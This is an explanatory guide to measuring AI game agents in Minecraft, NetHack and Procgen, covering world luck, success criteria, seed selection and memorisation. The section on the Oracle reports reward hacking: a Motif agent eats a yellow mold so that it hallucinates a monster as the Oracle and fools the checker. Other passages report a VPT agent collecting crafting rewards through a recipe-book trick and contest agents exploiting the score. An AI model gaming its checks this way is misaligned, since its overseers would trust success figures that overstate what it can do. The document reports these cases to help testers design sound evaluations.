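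Reading the code is often the quickest way to find such inputs. In NetBSD's source for Hack, NetHack's ancestor, the file *hack.unix.c* opens with a comment listing what the program uses the time for, including the random seed, the phase of the moon and the danger from the undead at midnight.

Response time is a hidden input in Minecraft, because the server normally advances twenty ticks per second whether or not the agent has decided what to do. If a language model takes ten seconds to reply, monsters can act for 200 ticks, so an agent can do worse just because its model provider is busy. Pausing the game during each reply prevents this but makes the task easier than real-time play.

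### What speedrunning shows about the world

Minecraft speedrunners compete under three rules about seeds, which gives a rough idea of how much the world matters to a very skilled player. In random-seed runs, the category in which Dream competed, players get an unfamiliar world. In filtered-seed runs, the world is also unfamiliar, but a program has checked that it contains certain useful things. In fixed-seed runs, players choose a world and practise in it for as long as they like.

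| Category | Fastest time | What the player knows about the map |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 6:39.813 | Nothing |
| Filtered seed | 4:13 or lower | Which useful structures the filter looks for |
| Fixed seed | 1:29.499 | Everything |

Skycrab holds the random-seed record, set in July 2026. KenanKardes holds the fixed-seed record, which *Minecraft Speedrun Leaderboard* (ice, 2026) lists to the millisecond. The filtered-seed figure is less certain. It comes from an undated video whose title calls the run a world record, so someone may have beaten it since.

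The random-seed record is about four and a half times as long as the fixed-seed record. Differences between players explain little of this gap, because the ratio was about the same in June 2025, when Lowkey held both records, at 6:50 and 1:32.

The gap of 2 minutes 27 seconds between random and filtered seeds comes mostly from the world. *Mod Update, New Filter, Rule Updates, and Reminders*, a notice to filtered-seed players, describes a filter that supplies buried treasure, ravines and the two Nether structures that players need most. The notice drops as obsolete an older rule against planning a route through a filtered world in advance, because players must now get their worlds through a dedicated mod. They therefore have little chance to rehearse a particular map, but they can practise the general sequence that a filter makes possible.

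The remaining gap, 2 minutes 44 seconds between filtered and fixed seeds, is harder to break down because fixed-seed players both know where everything is and have picked one of the best worlds anyone has found. A tester could separate the two effects by having skilled players try the fixed world without having seen it, and then again after practice. Their improvement would measure the effect of rehearsal, and the difference between their first attempts there and their first attempts in filtered worlds would measure the effect of the world.

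These records probably understate how much ordinary worlds differ. Random-seed players abandon most worlds within moments and continue only in promising ones, so their record already comes from an excellent world. An AI agent that has to play whatever world it gets faces a much wider range. Speedruns also measure time, and the world's effect on success depends on the time limit. With a five-minute limit, Lowkey's two record runs would have counted as one success and one failure.

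### Measuring each source of luck

The simplest check is to run a weak agent in every test world. It can press random keys or follow a short script. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) contains a good example of a script, which the researchers wrote to find out how much the language model in their own agent, NetPlay, added to its ready-made skills. The script has seven rules and always follows the first that applies:

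1. Close any open menu.
2. Fight hostile monsters nearby.
3. Below 60% health, try a potion or a prayer.
4. Eat when hungry.
5. Pick up potions and food.
6. If there is nothing left to explore, go to the next level.
7. Otherwise explore, and try kicking open doors.

A world where such an agent often succeeds is an easy one. In the agent B example, suppose a script succeeds half the time in the easy tenth of worlds and never in the others. With five runs per world, the script will succeed at least once in about 97% of the easy worlds (1 − 0.5⁵). The tester can then report agent B's results separately for the worlds where the script succeeded and the worlds where it failed, while keeping both groups in the overall average. The tester should not sort the worlds by agent B's own results, because any world where it happened to win would then look easy.

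A weak agent's scores can't separate easy worlds from hard ones if it fails in all of them. Random key presses will never kill the Ender Dragon, so every world would look equally hard on that task. Scoring the weak agent on early goals, such as making a first wooden tool, gives more information, but only about luck near the start. The full-moon case is a reason to use several kinds of weak agent, since a world that is easy for a script may not be easy for a language model.

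To find luck that enters later in a run, a tester can start the agent at a later stage and supply what it would need to get there. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* does this on a small scale with custom levels. In one, the agent starts with a ring that protects it from either fire or cold, so it doesn't need to find one, and has to choose which kind of enemy to fight. *EviCraft* also has isolated stages. To measure luck, the tester would run the same stage in many worlds and see how much the success rate varies between them.

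Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching the Netherin each of two worlds. With the same equipment, it then finds a fortress in 80% of runs in one world and 20% in the other. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing both is 72% in the first world and 18% in the second, and all of the difference comes from the Nether. The stages may not be independent, though, because an agent that has fought its way to the Nether may arrive hurt, short of food and with little time left, while one that starts there is usually fresh. Starting runs in the Nether also leaves out any earlier luck that would have carried over, such as finding a chest full of armour.

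With results from many worlds, a tester can look for the features that predict success. One way is a logistic regression, which models the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), as a function of distance:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × distance.

If *b* is −0.4 per 100 blocks, each additional 100 blocks cuts the odds of success by a third. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time when iron is beside the spawn would succeed about 35% of the time when it is 500 blocks away. The calculation has to treat runs in the same world as related, since they all share one distance. Ten worlds are too few to estimate the effects of several resources at once. Straight-line distance also doesn't account for mountains, rivers, or whether the agent can see the resource.

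A bigger weakness is that useful things tend to occur together. A village may have food, beds and iron, so a regression could attribute the beds' effect to the iron. Varying the spawn point within one world gives better causal evidence. The tester copies the world, starts some runs beside the village and others 500 blocks away, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the success rate falls from 80% beside the village to 30% at the distant spawn, the starting position caused the drop. Removing only the iron from the village would then show how much of the drop was due to iron.

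A spawn swap cannot detect luck that affects every starting point equally, such as a stronghold that is far from all of them. The tester may also pick places where the game would never start a player, which would exaggerate the role of the spawn. In NetHack, where a character normally begins on a staircase, it makes more sense to swap characters by running several roles with the same dungeon seed. This test is also imperfect, because the role changes parts of the dungeon.

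## Writing a success criterion that names the method

Lowkey's record Minecraft run began with a buried chest of iron ingots, and the speedrunning rules let him keep the time it saved. When an AI agent makes a find like this, the tester's success criterion determines whether the run still counts. An outcome criterion requires only an end state, such as holding a diamond. A method criterion also requires the agent to reach that state in a stated way, such as by mining the diamond.

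### Three ways to get a diamond

Suppose an agent starts with nothing and its task is to obtain a diamond. It can succeed in at least three ways:

| Route | What the agent must do | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mine a diamond after a search | Make an iron pickaxe, find ore hidden in rock, survive underground | Toolmaking, search and survival |
| Loot a village chest | Find a village and open the right chest | Exploration above ground |
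| Dig where a tool points | Make an iron pickaxe, dig to a known position | Toolmaking and survival, but no search |

A criterion that checks only the outcome gives all three the same mark, although the skills differ a great deal. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), an OpenAI project that trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft, notes that human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. An agent that happens to find a diamond in a chest skips both making the pickaxe and searching underground.

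If looted diamonds count, any world with a chest of diamonds near the spawn is also easy. A criterion that accepts only mined diamonds removes this source of luck, though ore can still be closer to the surface in some worlds than in others.

A task's name often does not show which skills it tests. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3,452 basic Minecraft tasks, defines each task by its goal alone and lets testers add constraints on when, where or how the agent must reach it. In one example, the task is to mine diamonds, and the starting world supplies both diamond ore and an iron pickaxe. An agent that passes has shown that it can mine, but not that it can make the pickaxe.

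### What the tools know

The third route is easy to miss because the search happens inside the agent's software. A language model might call a tool such as "mine a diamond ore", which searches the data for every block the game has loaded, picks a match and moves the agent to it. The match can be behind thirty blocks of solid rock. Mineflayer, the library that the Gemini 4 team's programs used, searches for blocks this way.

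Yi and colleagues built *EviCraft* to measure how much this matters. They ran the same agents in the same worlds under two conditions:

- In the sight-limited condition, the agent and its tools know about a block only if it has been in the agent's line of sight, within 64 blocks, or if the agent has touched or changed it. They forget a block after 20 seconds out of view.
- In the loaded-world condition, they can read every block and creature in the area that the server has loaded, which extends at least 64 blocks in each horizontal direction and from the bottom of the world to the top.

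The sight limit is otherwise generous. The agent sees in all directions at once, even in the dark, and always identifies block types correctly. The game also pauses while the model computes its next action.

Six language models played five runs in each of the ten worlds under each condition, for 600 runs in total. Three mid-sized models reached the diamond in 32% to 40% of their sight-limited runs and in 76% to 94% of their loaded-world runs. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached it in 72% of its sight-limited runs. A leaderboard that ignored the difference in tools could therefore rank Kimi below all three weaker models.

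Even with the sight limit, the mid-sized models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs, usually with more than 70% of the hour left, so toolmaking was not the problem. More time helped only a little. When Yi and colleagues doubled the time budget for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, its diamond rate rose from 32% to 46%, still about half of the 90% it reached in one hour in the loaded-world condition.

To find out where the difference arose, the researchers split the game into eleven stages and had DeepSeek v4.1 Flash play each one 30 times per condition, starting with the equipment it needed. In the five stages where nothing was hidden, it succeeded in 148 of 150 sight-limited runs and 149 of 150 loaded-world runs. The five stages that required a search looked very different:

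| Goal of the stage | Sight-limited successes | Loaded-world successes |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 11 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Ten blocks of obsidian | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Nether fortress | 7 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Active End portal | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Total | 41 of 150 | 125 of 150 |

Of the 109 sight-limited failures, 76 ran out of time and 33 ended in death. In the remaining stage, the agent started inside a fortress and had to kill a blaze. This was hard in both conditions, with 2 and 7 successes, so knowing where the blazes were did not help much with fighting them.

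All of these stage runs used the same world seed, so the success rates may not carry over to other worlds. But the effect also appeared with other seeds. In the full runs, the average score for Kimi and all three mid-sized models was higher in the loaded-world condition in all ten worlds.

The sight limit left enough information to find diamonds in the time allowed. Thirty human volunteers each played the diamond stage once with the limit in place, using the same tools as the agent. Twenty-two succeeded, twice the success rate of DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, and none died. The comparison does not measure search skill alone, because the volunteers saw the known blocks as a three-dimensional picture and the model received them as data.

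Yi and colleagues then tested a third condition, in which only the tools could read the loaded world. Everything that the model saw or asked about directly stayed sight-limited. The share of runs that reached the diamond changed as follows:

| Model | Sight-limited | Only tools read the loaded world | Loaded-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 32% | 80% | 90% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 32% | 88% | 76% |

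GLM's higher figure in the middle column may well be due to chance, since each percentage comes from 50 runs. But both models gained far more from their tools than a tester would guess from reading their prompts. Part of this gain came from a tool that digs a tunnel towards a chosen kind of block. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to it, the tool returned a target's position before breaking any blocks. Limiting that lookup to blocks the agent had seen lowered DeepSeek's diamond rate from 80% to 62%.

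*EviCraft*'s test for the diamond is an outcome criterion, because an agent passes by holding one. The benchmark also credits the diamond to any run that reaches a later milestone, since an agent might skip ahead with items from a village chest. Only one of the 600 runs received credit for the diamond without ever holding one. This figure does not separate mined diamonds from looted ones, because an agent that took a diamond from a chest would also have held it. A tester would need to check the log to claim that an agent had mined its diamond.

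### The Oracle that was not there

A checker can also record a success when the agent has not achieved the goal by any route. In one NetHack task, the agent must reach the Oracle, which Küttler and colleagues expected to require going down several staircases and often exploring whole levels. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent on this task with a reward of 50 points for finding the Oracle and smaller rewards for game messages that a language model had judged to be signs of progress. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time, while no earlier agent had made real progress without human demonstrations.

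When the researchers watched the agent play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Stay alive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appeared.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, chosen at random.
3. Stand near a monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacks.
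4. Wait until the monster happens to look like the Oracle.

The checker tested whether a character next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and at that moment one did.

This changed what counted as an easy world. For an agent that really searches for the Oracle, a dungeon is easier with the Oracle on the fifth level than on the ninth. For the hallucinating agent, the Oracle's depth made no difference, but an early yellow mold helped a lot. A tester sorting the dungeons by the Oracle's depth would have found no pattern in the results and might have concluded that the agent coped equally well with easy and hard dungeons.

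The success rate alone did not show this. Klissarov and colleagues also trained an agent after rewording the language model's instructions with little change in meaning, and that agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The case has since become a standard example of an agent exploiting its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 surprising results from AI research, but gives the success rate as 40%.

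Klissarov and colleagues repaired the criterion by requiring that the agent not be hallucinating when it stands by the Oracle. Agents trained on the repaired task still succeeded sometimes, but less often. The original agent, however, would have scored close to zero under the new rule because it hardly ever went downstairs. A more general repair would be to check the game's internal state to see which character is really there, which would rule out every kind of misleading appearance, including those caused by hallucination.

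Minecraft has had a similar problem. The agent from *Video PreTraining (VPT)* earned rewards for obtaining items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Dharna and colleagues describe how it learned to click an item in the recipe book and close its inventory before the game had filled the crafting grid. The item then appeared in the inventory, and the agent got its reward without using any materials. But the game had recorded no crafting, and the agent could not use the item. A tester should therefore check that a crafting table exists, even if it doesn't matter how the agent gets one.

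### What a depth measure rewards

Long games often give partial credit, which needs the same scrutiny. NetHack's built-in score is a poor guide to progress, because a player can win the game with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. It can also reward staying in safe areas. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* reports that some finalists' agents deliberately stayed on the upper levels and some ended their games once they passed a certain score.

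Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a benchmark that tests language models on six games, replaced the score with a measure based on records of human play. For each dungeon level, they calculated what share of the people who got that far went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which rises as a character defeats monsters. An agent's progress is the higher of the two:

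progress = max(share of humans who won after reaching its dungeon level, share who won after reaching its experience level).

An agent that never gets past the first level of either kind scores 0%, and one that wins the game scores 100%.

Because only the higher figure counts, the measure rewards depth even when the agent is far too weak to survive there. *Agent Plasticity* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1, in the game that ended with an ill-judged prayer and a score of 576. People who reach dungeon level 11 have usually become strong on the way, and their later wins reflect that strength, but the formula gives the same credit to a character with 18 hit points that is about to die.

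Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the people who reach dungeon level 11 go on to win. The digging agent would then score 10%, though its own chance of winning was close to zero. Taking the lower of the two figures instead would give it 0%, but an agent that had grown strong without leaving the first level would also score 0%. Reporting dungeon level and experience level separately avoids having to choose between the two figures.

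The difference matters for real agents. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) found that AutoAscend, the hand-written program that won the 2021 NetHack Challenge, tends either to spend a very long time on the first level and die without going much further, or to descend quickly, sometimes as far as level 11. The same program therefore gets very different scores when performance is measured by depth. Luck also affects depth, because a trap door can drop a character to a lower level, and an Archeologist starts with a pick-axe and can dig down from the first turn.

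The agent's tools also affect how far it gets. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models either NetHack's basic commands or a library of 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. The skills raised average progress on the *BALROG* measure from 0.69% to 1.98%. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with the skills and in 3% without them. The game settings and observation format were the same both times, so the gain came from what the tools could do, whereas in *EviCraft* it came from the information they contained. A result in either game describes the model and its tools together, so a criterion that omits the tools leaves out part of what the tester measured.

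### Steps for writing the criterion

1. Write the claim in one sentence, including the method. For example: "Starting with nothing, this agent can mine iron, make an iron pickaxe, and find and mine a diamond within an hour of game time."

2. Turn each verb into an event that the game's log records. "Holds a diamond" describes a state, and a chest can produce it. "Broke a diamond ore and picked up the diamond" describes events. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a system that writes game skills as small programs, the success condition for placing a torch is that a torch exists. Read literally, a torch that was already there would satisfy it. A condition that the agent placed the torch would be safer.

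3. List the prerequisites in order. *CODE-SHARP* does this well. The agent can start the torch skill only when it holds at least one torch, and the program names the earlier skill that produces one. For a diamond, the list should go back only as far as the claim does. If the claim is about finding diamonds and says nothing about making tools, it does not matter where the pickaxe came from.

4. List the routes that do not count, such as chests, trades, gifts from other players and server commands. Every chest in reach of the spawn is a possible shortcut, so the inventory of lucky features from the previous section is a good place to start.

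5. State what the tools may read, and enforce it in the software that runs them. An agent can ignore a rule in its prompt, and a tool never sees the prompt at all.

6. Tell the agent which method counts. An agent that has been asked only to obtain a diamond has no reason to leave one in a chest.

7. Run the criterion on examples that people have already labelled, and correct it until it agrees with them.

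For the fifth step, Yi and colleagues describe a test that needs no language model. They built pairs of worlds that differed only in something the agent had not seen, then ran the same script in both. In one pair, they sealed a diamond ore behind a wall at one of two places. A sight-limited tool must behave identically in both worlds, and theirs did, finding nothing in either. In the loaded-world condition, the script went straight to the ore each time. In another test, they moved a sheep out of sight after the script had detected it. The sight-limited tool walked to the sheep's old position and correctly failed to shear it, while the loaded-world tool went to the new position.

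The labelled examples in the seventh step should include many runs that ought to fail. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a set of three tasks about computer work, includes 4 honest solutions and 40 bad ones, and states which part of the scoring must give each bad solution a zero. A tester can do the same for Minecraft by playing a few bad runs by hand, taking a diamond from a chest in one and using a server command in another, then checking that the intended line of the criterion rejects each.

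Mistakes in the criterion do the most damage when successes are rare. Suppose an agent really mines a diamond in 10% of runs, and the criterion wrongly passes one in ten of the others. The measured rate is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19, or 19%,

which is almost double the true figure. Thirty-six labelled failures, all correctly rejected, would leave room for an error rate of nearly 10%. Getting the upper end of the 95% interval down to 1% would take 368. When few runs pass, it is much cheaper to have someone check every pass by hand, along with every run that obtained a diamond but failed the method criterion.

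Automatic judges need this check as well. Zheng and colleagues use a model to grade frames from a video of the run, and report 91.5% agreement with human ratings. That is good enough for grading how well an agent decorated a cave, but it would be risky for a rare success, because even a small share of false passes among the disagreements could outnumber the real ones. A video also can't show what data a tool read before the digging location was selected.

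### A criterion for mining a diamond

The following pseudocode checks the claim in the first step, with the hour written as 72,000 ticks.

```
function judge(log):

    log = events in log up to tick 72,000

    if log has missing events, a server command
       or help from another player:
        return INVALID

    if the agent never really held a diamond:
        return NO_DIAMOND

    # each step must be complete before the next one
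    steps = [
        agent mined 3 iron ore,
        agent smelted 3 iron ingots,
        agent crafted an iron pickaxe,
        agent broke a diamond ore with an iron pickaxe,
        agent picked up the diamond that fell
    ]

    for each diamond ore the agent broke:
        if steps happened in order, ending with this ore
           and no tool used this ore's position
               before the agent had a clear view of it:
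            return MINED

    return OTHER_ROUTE
```

The function puts each valid run into one of three groups, so a tester can calculate both success rates from the same runs. The outcome rate counts MINED and OTHER_ROUTE, and the method rate counts only MINED. The tester should investigate invalid runs and report how many there were, because dropping them silently would be another way to select good results.

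The word "really" excludes items that appear in the inventory without existing, as in the recipe-book trick. The program would check for an event that gave the agent the diamond, such as a pickup or a transfer from a chest.

An agent that finds some iron in a chest can still pass if it also mines three iron ores, enough for a pickaxe. Without this allowance, the program would have to trace individual ingots, which the game does not label. The list starts at iron because the claim does, so an agent that looted its stone pickaxe would also pass. A tester could include earlier tools by adding them to the list in the same way.

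An agent that loots one diamond and later mines another also passes, since it has shown the skill. If the agent uses an ordinary block search, the line about tools will reject almost every mined diamond. A tester who sees this should limit the tools and rerun the test, because the old runs contain no evidence about whether the agent could have found the ore by itself.

### Whether a method criterion punishes ingenuity

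One objection is that method criteria penalise agents for being clever. Human players routinely open chests in Minecraft, and an agent that thinks of searching a village may be showing better judgement than one that digs for an hour. The tester's list of approved steps could also reflect a lack of imagination. Dharna and colleagues recount how AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move so unconventional that some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. Go players learn to play that kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. A judge who required orthodox play would have rejected one of the most admired moves in the game's history.

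Zheng and colleagues make a reasonable case for defining a task by its goal, which is a good argument against using a method criterion alone. If the claim is that an agent can obtain diamonds, a looted diamond is a success. They also rate creativity separately, so an unusual solution can earn credit without changing what counts as success. The argument doesn't extend to the hallucinating NetHack agent. Its solution was ingenious, but it never reached the Oracle, so its runs should fail an outcome criterion too.

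The best response is to publish both rates and explain the gap between them. Imagine an agent that can mine a diamond in 30% of runs in any world. Two of the ten test worlds have a village near the spawn with a diamond in a chest. The agent has been asked only to obtain a diamond, and in those two worlds it loots the chest and stops in 80% of runs. In the other 20% it misses the chest and has to mine. Its results would be:

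| | Village worlds (2) | Other worlds (8) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained a diamond | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| Mined a diamond | 6% | 30% | 25% |

The gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from two worlds. Someone who saw only the 41% would overestimate the agent's ability to find ore. Publishing the gap for each world shows which worlds produced the extra successes.

The 25% also understates the agent's true mining rate of 30%, because the agent usually had no reason to mine in the village worlds. The instructions have to state the method, since the method rate measures mining skill properly only if the agent knows that a looted diamond will not count. *EviCraft*'s instructions tell agents to "use legitimate in-game methods", which allows them to loot chests. A tester who wants both the mining rate and the rate of getting a diamond by any method could run the agent under each set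 of instructions, which doubles the number of runs, or let each run continue after a looted diamond until the agent mines one or time runs out.

Publishing two rates also lets a laboratory put the more flattering one in its headline. The tester can prevent this by recording, before the first run, which rate the claim depends on and how many runs are planned.

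## Choosing and fixing the test worlds

The plan a tester records before the first run must also specify which worlds the agent will play. The tester defines a population of worlds, draws seeds from it, applies any exclusions, saves the remaining worlds and decides who may see the seeds.

### Defining the population

The population of worlds that a success rate describes depends on the game version and the generator's settings. A description such as "Minecraft 1.21.1, default world type, Easy difficulty, at the game's own spawn point" lets another tester draw from the same population, whereas "Minecraft worlds" is too vague.

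Changing the generator's settings can turn one game into many different tests. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) presents a survival game with 20 tasks that share rules and rewards and differ only in their worlds. For the climbing task, the generator puts food only where the agent must climb to reach it. An agent that succeeds in 60% of these worlds can climb fairly well, but its success rate doesn't measure how it would do on an ordinary island, where it might never need to climb.

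Some generators already leave out bad starts. In Procgen's game Miner, where a falling boulder ends the run, Cobbe and colleagues' generator never places an object next to the player. Anyone who tests on Miner therefore leaves out these starts too, even if they don't know it.

The clearest definition of the population of test worlds is the generator's own instructions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MiniHack, a toolkit for building small NetHack tasks. MiniHack levels come from short text files that mix fixed and random parts. One example has a fixed map, five traps in random places and a 10% chance of some gold. Publishing the file and the game version lets other testers know exactly what the population is.

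### Drawing the seeds

The safest method is to draw seeds at random from the generator's full range and keep the list. For *EviCraft*, Yi and colleagues used ten consecutive seeds, 100 to 109. Consecutive seeds are a reasonable substitute for a random draw if the generator scrambles its seeds well enough that neighbouring numbers give unrelated worlds. They are also somewhat reassuring evidence against hand-picking, because picking easy worlds one at a time would usually produce scattered numbers.

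A tester could still choose between blocks. If one world in ten is easy, a block of ten has a 7% chance of containing three or more easy worlds. Someone who inspects ten separate blocks has a 52% chance of finding at least one such block, and could then publish it as a range that doesn't look hand-picked.

Testers can also change their test worlds by accident. Procgen's software picks a different subset of test levels each time unless the tester fixes the selection, as Keshari (2026) notes in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*. Keshari compared two neural network designs on the Procgen game Heist, testing the same trained agents on three subsets of levels. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so whether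 the difference counted as significant would have depended on which subset was used.

### Excluding worlds

In each of *EviCraft*'s saved worlds, the agent starts on solid ground with room above its head, full health and food, and an empty inventory. Moving five of the ten spawns away from shores and treetops sensibly stopped an awkward first minute from dominating an hour-long test. But it also means the sample represents worlds with adjusted starting points rather than the game's own.

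The effect could be large. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs from ordinary spawns and 10% from shores and treetops, and half of all natural spawns are of the second kind. Its success rate from natural spawns is

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25, or 25%.

If moving the bad spawns makes them as good as the others, the measured rate rises to 40%. A report that gives the 40% without mentioning that spawns were moved would overstate how well the agent performs from the game's original spawns.

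This problem affects *EviCraft*'s main comparison much less. The sight-limited and loaded-world runs began from identical saved worlds, so moving the spawns did not give either condition a better start. The absolute rates, however, may depend on the adjusted spawns. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 72% diamond rate, for example, could be lower from natural spawns.

Removing impossible worlds usually matters less. If 1% of levels are unsolvable and an agent solves 50% of all levels, dropping the impossible ones raises its score only to 50.5%. A good exclusion rule has the following features:

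- It refers to the world and not to any agent's results, for example "reject a spawn with no tree within 200 blocks that the player can reach without swimming".
- A script applies it to the seeds in order and takes the next seed whenever it rejects one.
- The tester fixes it before any agent runs.
- The report gives the rule, the number of rejected seeds and every change to a spawn.

Fixing the worlds before seeing the results matters because testers scrutinize failures more than successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten worlds, and the tester then notices that two of the failures began on tiny islands. Dropping those two as unfair raises the score from 50% to 63%. The tester probably would not have looked as hard for unfair advantages among the five successes.

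Readers who know how many seeds were rejected can work out how much the exclusions could change the success rate. If the rule rejects 20% of seeds and the agent succeeds in 50% of the rest, its success rate over all natural worlds must lie between 40%, if it always fails in the rejected worlds, and 60%, if it always succeeds in them. Running the agent in a few rejected worlds would narrow this range.

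A precise rule also lets other people extend the test. To make an eleventh *EviCraft* world, they would need to know the minimum distance allowed between the spawn and the water, and how far inland to move a spawn that is too close.

### Freezing the worlds

A snapshot, a copy of the world saved before anyone plays it, preserves the terrain and the agent's starting state even if a later game update changes the generator. *EviCraft* uses snapshots of Minecraft 1.21.1 worlds, and all five runs by a model in a given world and condition start from the same snapshot.

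Minecraft generates distant terrain only as a player approaches, so a snapshot contains only the terrain generated so far. An agent walking in a straight line for an hour could get more than 15,000 blocks from its spawn. Generating all the terrain within that distance would take a lot of computing time and storage, but a tester can generate the few thousand blocks around the spawn, where most runs will take place, before taking the snapshot. To reproduce terrain further away, the tester needs to keep the exact game program and its settings along with the snapshot.

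The software around the game needs freezing too. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* reports that the organisers fixed minor bugs during the first month, then froze the environment at version 0.7.3 and used that version for every evaluation.

Evaluators also need to control the clock. In NetHack, this means setting the date and hour to avoid a full moon. In Minecraft, it means deciding whether the game pauses while the model generates its next action, as it does in *EviCraft*.

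Testers can replay a recorded run to check that the freeze worked. Avalon is deterministic, so the same seed and actions always give the same result. If a replay in a deterministic game ends differently on another machine, the game or its settings are different. In games with chance events during play, testers can still compare the starting terrain and inventory.

### Four designs

The same population can supply several kinds of test:

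| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed world | How a change to the agent or its tools affects results there | The success rate in other worlds |
| Small fixed set | Differences between agents in the same worlds, and between worlds | A precise success rate for the population |
| Fresh world for every run | The average success rate for the population | How reliably the agent succeeds in any one world |
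| Set balanced by difficulty | The success rate in each kind of world, including rare ones | The population's success rate, unless the tester reweights |

One fixed world is useful for finding causes. *EviCraft*'s isolated stages all use one seed, so the terrain stays constant while the agent's access to information changes. Cobbe and colleagues also use single levels to test exploration, one in each of eight Procgen games. They picked these levels by hand because random play would almost never earn a reward there. Their standard agent still scored zero after 200 million steps of training, which shows how hard those levels are to explore but doesn't measure the agent's average score.

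A small fixed set, such as the ten worlds in *EviCraft*, allows repeated runs in each world but can easily contain too many or too few easy ones. Using a fresh world for each run keeps one lucky or unlucky world from affecting several results. This suits games that cost little to run, such as NetHack, where each submission in the final phase of the 2021 challenge played 4,096 games. Running a large language model in Minecraft costs far more, which is one reason to use small sets.

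A balanced set makes sure that rare kinds of world appear in the test. Its plain average is not the population's success rate, however, because it gives rare and common worlds equal weight. To correct this, the tester multiplies the success rate in each kind of world by that kind's natural frequency and adds up the results:

population rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w_k**r_k*,

where *w* is the share of natural worlds of each kind, *r* is the agent's success rate in them, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a tester sorts worlds by the distance from the spawn to the nearest iron and tests ten of each kind:

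| Nearest iron | Worlds tested | Natural share | Success rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 10 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Middling | 10 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Far | 10 | 60% | 10% | 6% |

The plain average is 46.7%, but the reweighted rate is 9% + 12% + 6% = 27%. Using the plain average as the agent's success rate in ordinary worlds would overstate that rate by almost three quarters.

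A tester can estimate the natural share of each kind of world by generating worlds without running an agent and counting how many are of each kind. A thousand randomly drawn worlds would be enough to measure a 10% share to within about two percentage points. The test worlds within each kind should also be chosen at random, since reweighting cannot correct the bias from picking, for example, the ten easiest distant-iron worlds.

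Reweighting requires a natural frequency to match. The easy, medium, hard and expert levels in *Agentick* have no natural mix because they are settings that somebody selects. A tester can report each level separately or state the chosen weights.

### Memorised worlds

In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues measured how much agents rely on memorising particular worlds. For each of Procgen's 16 games, they trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on unseen levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

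In a second experiment, every training run began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level only after completing the current one. In most games, agents learned to complete the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the games. Cobbe and colleagues called the earlier success "an illusion of meaningful progress". They recommended training on 500 levels, or 200 on the easy setting, and testing on unseen ones.

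*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this split, training agents on levels 0 to 199 and testing them on an unlimited number of levels starting at 200. The test seeds are public, but there are so many that memorising a few would help little.

Keshari's work in 2026 shows that the gap between training and test scores can be misleading without a third number, the score from pressing random keys. The agents below trained on 200 levels:

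| Game and training steps | Gap between training and new levels | Score on new levels | Random play on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, 8 million | 1.55 | 5.93 | 1.17 |
| Heist, 8 million | 1.54 | 2.88 | 3.15 |
| Heist, 25 million | 3.94 | 3.00 | 3.15 |

The first two gaps are almost identical, but the Miner agents had learned something that worked on new levels and the Heist agents apparently had not. Agents in Heist score 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. After the longer training, they completed about 69% of their training levels but only 30% of new ones, while random play completed about 32% of the new ones. The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so training time may not explain the whole change. Even so, testing these agents only on their training levels would have made them look skilled, although they did no better than random play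 on new levels.

Samvelyan recommends measuring generalisation in MiniHack by training agents on a limited number of seeds and testing them on held-out seeds or on the full range of levels. Comparisons should also use the same actions, observations, reward, character and maximum run length, since any of these can change the difficulty.

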